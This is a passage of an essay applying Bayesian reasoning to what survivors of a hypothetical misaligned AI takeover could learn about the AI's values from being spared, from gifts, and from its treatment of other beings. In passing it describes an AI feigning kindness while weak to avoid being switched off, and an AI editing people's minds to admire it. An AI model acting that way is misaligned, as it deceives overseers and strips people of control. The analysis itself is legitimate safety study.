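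H is a hypothesis about the AI, and S is the observation that it spared humanity. P(H), the prior, is the probability of H before anyone takes S into account. P(S | H) is the probability that the AI would spare humanity if H were true. P(S) is the average of that probability over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. P(H | S) is the probability survivors should assign to H after taking S into account. All these probabilities assume that a misaligned AI has already taken over.

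This example illustrates the rule with 100 hypothetical takeovers, divided among four kinds of AI. The figures are invented.

| What the AI is like | Takeovers | Chance of sparing | Takeovers with survivors | Probability after sparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly humanlike values | 10 | 90% | 9 | 20% |
| Restraint only | 20 | 80% | 16 | 36% |
| No care, but outside or practical reasons | 40 | 50% | 20 | 44% |
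| No reason to spare anyone | 30 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Humanity survives in 45 of the 100 takeovers. The AI has broadly humanlike values in 9 of those 45, so survival raises the probability of such values from 10 percent to 20 percent. The most likely explanation for survival is still that the AI doesn't care about people at all.

The improvement isn't larger because survival hardly helps to distinguish an AI with humanlike values from one with nothing but restraint. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another, is only 90/80, or 1.125, for these two. Against all the alternatives together, which spare humanity in 36 takeovers out of 90, the ratio is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. That changes the odds on humanlike values from 1:9 to 1:4. A little under half of the gain comes from ruling out the AIs that had no reason to spare anyone,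 since that leaves 70 takeovers, and the 10 by AIs with humanlike values are already 14 percent of those.

The estimate depends on how often an AI that doesn't care about people would spare them for some other reason. The probability of humanlike values would rise to only 15 percent if this happened 90 percent of the time instead of 50, and to 31 percent if it happened 10 percent of the time.

The priors matter too, and they depend on how the AI came to be misaligned. According to a comment under the forum question *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice*, an AI is more likely to care about human welfare if its misalignment came from companies racing each other under economic pressure. Survivors who knew their AI's history could therefore start with much better priors than anyone has now.

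### The most that survival could teach anyone

No chance of sparing can be greater than 1. Putting P(S | H) = 1 into Bayes' rule gives a limit that holds for every hypothesis and every choice of numbers:

P(H | S) ≤ P(H) / P(S).

Survival can multiply the probability of a hypothesis by at most one divided by the prior probability of survival. In the example, the limit is 1/0.45, or about 2.2, and the probability of humanlike values came close to it by doubling. Survival can lower a probability by any factor, even to zero, as it does for the hypothesis that the AI has no reason to spare anyone.

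In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates a 25 percent chance of human extinction after an AI takeover. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 percent chance that a small motive isn't enough, for instance because the AIs are impatient. That leaves roughly a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives, and for AIs that don't want rapid industrial growth, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial growth at 15 percent. AIs that actively want to kill people, or do something as bad to them, add about 4 percentage points, and killing during the takeover adds about 5.

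If survival has a 75 percent chance, as Greenblatt estimates, learning that it happened can multiply the probability of any hypothesis about the AI's values by at most 1.33. Someone who gave humanlike values a 10 percent chance could then raise that to no more than 13.3 percent. The true limit is slightly lower, because Greenblatt counts people uploaded against their considered wishes as dead, whereas an AI that uploaded them would have spared humanity in the broad sense. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort", and one reader complained of never knowing how seriously to take such percentages, but even a rough estimate limits the update, since any chance of survival above 50 percent keeps the multiplier below 2.

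With a 5 percent chance of survival, the limit is 20. So the people who most expect extinction could learn the most from survival. Yudkowsky and Soares are presumably among them, though they don't give a number. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of their online supplement, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, but they say the title of their book doesn't express complete certainty. They compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

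A large possible increase doesn't mean a high final probability. If AIs with humanlike values would spare people nine times in ten, someone who gives survival a 5 percent chance can't give such values a 10 percent chance, because those AIs alone would produce survivors in 9 percent of takeovers. The prior for humanlike values has to be below 5.6 percent. Survival would raise a prior of 1 percent to 18 percent, and a prior of 0.1 percent to only 1.8 percent. The final probability depends on how much of the total chance of survival comes from each hypothesis. A pessimist who thinks nearly all of it would come from trade or whim would learn a great deal from survival, but almost none of it would concern humanlike values.

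Levin thinks analysts of AI takeover too readily assume that the AI would be perfectly rational, when current models that defy people have usually slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or malicious persona. He uses this to argue that an AI might exterminate humanity even if doing so badly harmed its own interests. But an AI that erratic could presumably also spare people for no good reason, and its decision would then be poor evidence of any lasting goal.

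A survivor might know only that she herself is alive. That is less probable than humanity's survival, so it could change her estimates more. Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die after a takeover, so on his figures her survival could at most double the probability of any claim about the AI. Levin expects about 89 percent to die, which allows a factor of 9. Much of this evidence, though, would be about how many people the AI spared. If she had thought it equally likely that the AI would keep everybody or one person in a hundred, her survival would favor the first possibility by 100 to 1.

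### Care and trade in the published estimates

Several people have estimated how much of humanity's chance of survival would come from an AI's own care and how much from outside compensation. Their estimates also bear on what survivors should conclude about the galaxies, though none of them was asking about that.

Greenblatt gave a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough to keep humans alive for its own sake. He also gave a 75 percent chance that trade would make it worth their while, assuming that the AIs care about acausal trade and that nobody else offers them more for some other outcome. Because the 75 percent depends on those conditions, it is not his estimate of the overall chance that trade would save humans.

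Let q be the chance that both conditions hold. If care and trade were independent, the AI would have at least one of the two motives with probability

1 − 0.65 × (1 − 0.75q).

With q at 1, the chance of a motive is 84 percent, and learning that the AI had one would raise the probability that it cared from 35 percent to 42 percent. With q at one half, the chance of a motive is 59 percent, and the probability of care also rises to 59 percent. Survival is therefore weaker evidence of care when trade is more reliable. Greenblatt accepts that care and trade are correlated. With the same individual probabilities, correlation would make survival somewhat better evidence of care, because trade alone would save humanity in fewer cases. These figures are for care of any kind, which includes more than humanlike values.

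When asked, Greenblatt guessed that 60 percent of his optimism came from trade and 40 percent from the AI's own care, but he said he didn't really know.

A reader who commented on the Redwood Research copy of his notes was far more pessimistic, and could not give more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that AIs would have any reason to keep people around. The reader gave 1 percent to preferences that an AI picks up in training, 1 percent to acausal trade with humans in other branches of history, and 5 to 10 percent to trade with aliens, causal or acausal. If these cases are separate and cover every way people might survive, the total is between 7 and 12 percent. Survival would then raise the probability that the AI cares about people from 1 percent to between 8 and 14 percent, and there would be at least a 70 percent chance that it spared them because of trade with aliens. Even the 1 percent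 was for restraint rather than humanlike values. The reader imagined an AI that counts each killing as a small loss and gives people only what they need to stay alive and plausibly happy.

The critic who gave niceness at most about a 25 percent chance expected little from trade. Without doubts about their own model, the critic would have put the chance of trade saving people from something like death below 1 percent. Suppose such a person gave trade a 1 percent chance of saving humanity and care a 5 percent chance. If humanity survived, the probability that care was the reason would be 83 percent. Two people who both expected humanity to die could therefore disagree about whether its survival was due to trade with aliens or the AI's own care.

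### What the AI gives beyond survival

Survivors would know how the AI kept them, and in the invented example this matters more than the fact that they were alive.

Suppose the AI gives humans far more than they need to survive, perhaps a few thousand galaxies when one planet would have been enough. Assume that an AI that spares people is this generous 50 percent of the time if it has broadly humanlike values, 5 percent of the time if it has only restraint, and 2 percent of the time if its reasons are outside or practical. Of the 45 takeovers with survivors, 5.7 would then include such a gift: 4.5 from humanlike values, 0.8 from restraint and 0.4 from outside or practical reasons. The probability of humanlike values is therefore 4.5/5.7, or about 79 percent, up from 20 percent after sparing alone and 10 percent before that. The gift has a likelihood ratio of 15 for humanlike values, compared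 with 2.25 for sparing.

But most survivors in this example never get the gift. In the other 39.3 takeovers, people receive little more than they need, and the probability of humanlike values falls to 4.5/39.3, or 11.5 percent, which is almost back to the prior. Learning that humanity survived gives some reason to be hopeful about the galaxies, but most of that reason would disappear if the AI turned out to have handed over one planet and kept everything else.

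Survivors should judge a gift by what the AI gave up, not by how large it looks to them. A month's delay would already lose the AI nearly seven billion stars. If a patient AI accepted that delay, giving people one more star would add almost nothing to its loss, however magnificent the star seemed to people who had expected to die. Leaving the Earth intact is a better sign than giving people a star because it could delay the AI much longer. Greenblatt thinks that delay would be less than three years and probably less than one, which is still up to a few dozen times the month that shelters might take.

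### Freedom, editing and timing

Leaving people free and unaltered would suggest restraint, but if the AI edited them, the changes would show what it valued. If it made people more curious and more patient with each other, it probably valued curiosity and patience, and might want those traits in other galaxies too. If it made them admire the AI, it probably wanted admiration. The pessimistic reader on Redwood's site expects the second outcome when some of the developers' aims for humans survive in a misaligned AI. In 99 percent of such cases, by the reader's made-up figure, crude simulated humans would praise the AI's work all day.

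Editing the survivors' minds would also damage their ability to judge what their survival shows about the AI's values. People altered to approve of everything would conclude that the AI was using the galaxies well, whatever it did with them. They could trust that conclusion only if they had some record from before the editing and some reason to think the AI hadn't changed the record too.

How the AI treated people who refused to be uploaded would also be evidence of why it spared humanity. One critic of Greenblatt argued that stored scans would suit more buyers than living people would, because the AI could rebuild the solar system later for anyone who wanted it. Greenblatt thinks an AI might quite naturally have a rule against uploading people who regard it as death. If the AI respected refusals when scans would have sold better, it was probably paying attention to what people wanted. That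 would favor care over trade as the explanation, unless its buyers had asked it to respect refusals.

The critic observed that an AI would have to decide what to do with humanity before it had built its largest computers, when it wouldn't yet know whether aliens existed or acausal trade worked. If it protected living people from the first day, before it could have found anyone to trade with, its own care would be a better explanation than trade. If AIs with either kind of care do this 70 percent of the time, and other AIs that spare humanity do it 20 percent of the time, then in the original example the probability of humanlike values rises from 20 to 29 percent, restraint from 36 to 52, and outside or practical reasons fall from 44 to 19. Early protection would therefore be good evidence that the AI cared, but it couldn't show which kind of care it had.

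Greenblatt would give early protection less weight, because he finds it fairly plausible that AIs could carry out real acausal trade before their industry threatened anyone. A cautious AI might also keep everyone alive until it knew what they were worth. It would be more telling if the AI scanned everyone, let their bodies die, and revived them a million years later. Survivors should then strongly suspect that it did so as part of a trade with someone else.

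The AI's treatment of other species would help to show whether it spared humans out of restraint or as part of a trade, since a trading partner who asked for humans to be spared might not have asked for whales. It would help less in identifying humanlike values, because people have those values and still keep hens in battery cages. The AI's treatment of weak aliens would be a cleaner test, though survivors confined to Earth would probably never learn the result. Training on human writing might give an AI a special attachment to humans or whales, but hardly to creatures unknown on Earth. If it found a planet of them and left them alone, general restraint would be the natural explanation, although an AI engaged in acausal trade might do the same.

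Multiplying the ratios for all these signs would wrongly treat the signs as separate pieces of evidence. A ratio of 15 for a generous gift and a ratio of 3 for leaving people free would combine to 45 only if, within each hypothesis, generous AIs were no more likely than stingy ones to leave people free. Generous AIs probably would be more likely to do so, which would make the combined ratio smaller than 45.

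### The firing squad

No human could observe humanity's extinction, so it may seem that survivors learn nothing from being alive.

Philosophers have argued over the same point about fine-tuning, the apparent fact that life could exist only if the constants of physics fell within narrow ranges. Some take this as evidence that somebody designed the universe. The usual reply is that we could not have found ourselves in a universe without life, so we shouldn't be surprised. John Leslie answered with a story about a prisoner in front of a firing squad. Fifty marksmen fire and all miss. If they hadn't missed, the prisoner wouldn't be there to wonder about it, but he would be foolish to leave it at that, since it is much more likely that they missed on purpose than by accident.

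Elliott Sober disagreed. Suppose someone fishes a lake with a net that can't hold fish shorter than ten inches, and catches only longer ones. The catch is no evidence that the lake lacks small fish, because the net would have caught only longer fish either way. Sober thought the prisoner's observation had the same defect, because a prisoner who can observe anything will observe that he is alive, whatever the marksmen intended.

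Jonathan Weisberg replied in *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) that this view would force Sober to reject plainly correct inferences in ordinary life. He traced the error to a confusion about which facts to treat as background when working out likelihoods. If the prisoner treats his survival as background, even though it is what he is trying to explain, it becomes certain under every hypothesis and can't count for or against any of them.

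To see what goes wrong with Sober's rule, suppose we change the worked example slightly, so that an AI with no reason to spare anyone has a one in a thousand chance of leaving survivors by oversight. Under the rule, survivors should still think it 30 percent likely that their AI had no reason to spare them, because they were bound to find themselves alive whichever hypothesis was true. Applying Bayes' rule to their survival gives less than a tenth of a percent. An alien astronomer who saw lights on Earth after the takeover would get the lower figure, and Sober's objection wouldn't apply to her, because she would have been there to see the lights go out if everyone had died. If she sent the survivors her calculation, it would be strange for them to have to reject it merely because it was about them.

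The dispute over the universe's fine-tuning continues. *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation* defends fine-tuning arguments against objections including observation bias. The forum essay *Leslie's Firing Squad Can't Save the Fine-Tuning Argument* argues against them, but without relying on Sober's idea of a selection effect. Survivors of a takeover don't need this dispute settled, because they were alive before the takeover, like the prisoner before the shots, whereas nobody was around before the constants of physics were fixed. The survivors could have written down beforehand how likely each of the four hypotheses made sparing, sealed the paper, and opened it afterwards.

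The selection effect does prevent survivors from treating their own case as a fair sample of takeovers and concluding that AIs usually spare people. If AIs had taken over a hundred planets and killed everyone on ninety-nine, the only people left would be on the hundredth. Survivors have to estimate the overall chance of sparing from other evidence, such as what they know about how AIs form their goals. This problem doesn't affect evidence from how the AI treats the people it spares, because there would be survivors to observe it whether the AI was generous or mean.

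### Sparing people in order to look harmless

An AI might also spare humans because it wants somebody to think well of it. While it is weak, it has a reason to seem kind to the people who could switch it off, so its kindness before a takeover is poor evidence of its values. Once it controls the world, it gains little by deceiving people who can't hurt it, so it would have to be trying to impress some other powerful group, such as aliens or the makers of a simulation.

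The forum essay *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes that humanity broadcast a message asking aliens to treat any AI they meet more favorably if it has treated its creators well, and promising to apply the same rule to AIs that aliens create. An AI that expected to meet someone who had heard the message would have a practical reason to keep humans alive and give them decent lives. The essay adds that the message would at least become part of the AI's training data, and might lead a superintelligence to give more weight to the possibility of aliens.

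Such a message would make an uncaring AI more likely to spare people. If it raised that chance from 50 to 80 percent in the worked example, humanity would survive 57 takeovers out of 100 instead of 45, but survivors could put the probability that the AI has humanlike values at only 16 percent instead of 20. Survival would be weaker evidence of humanlike values, but most people would surely accept that in exchange for the lives saved.

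The effect on generosity as evidence could be greater. Suppose aliens were known to look for generous treatment, and uncaring AIs that spared people therefore gave lavish gifts 20 percent of the time instead of 2. With the other original figures unchanged, a lavish gift would raise the probability of humanlike values to 48 percent, not 79. Aliens who used the rule to predict how an AI would treat them would have the same difficulty, because an uncaring AI could make a good impression with only a billionth of its resources.

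Survivors who suspected that the AI had spared them only to impress aliens could look at how it treated beings other than its creators. If the aliens had promised to judge it only on its treatment of its creators, that promise would give it no reason to be kind to whales or to the digital workers that build its probes. If those were flourishing too, a wish to impress aliens would explain less of what the survivors saw. A cautious AI might foresee this and treat them well in case somebody checked. But if fear of inspection led it to treat every mind in every galaxy well, those minds would still be living decent lives.
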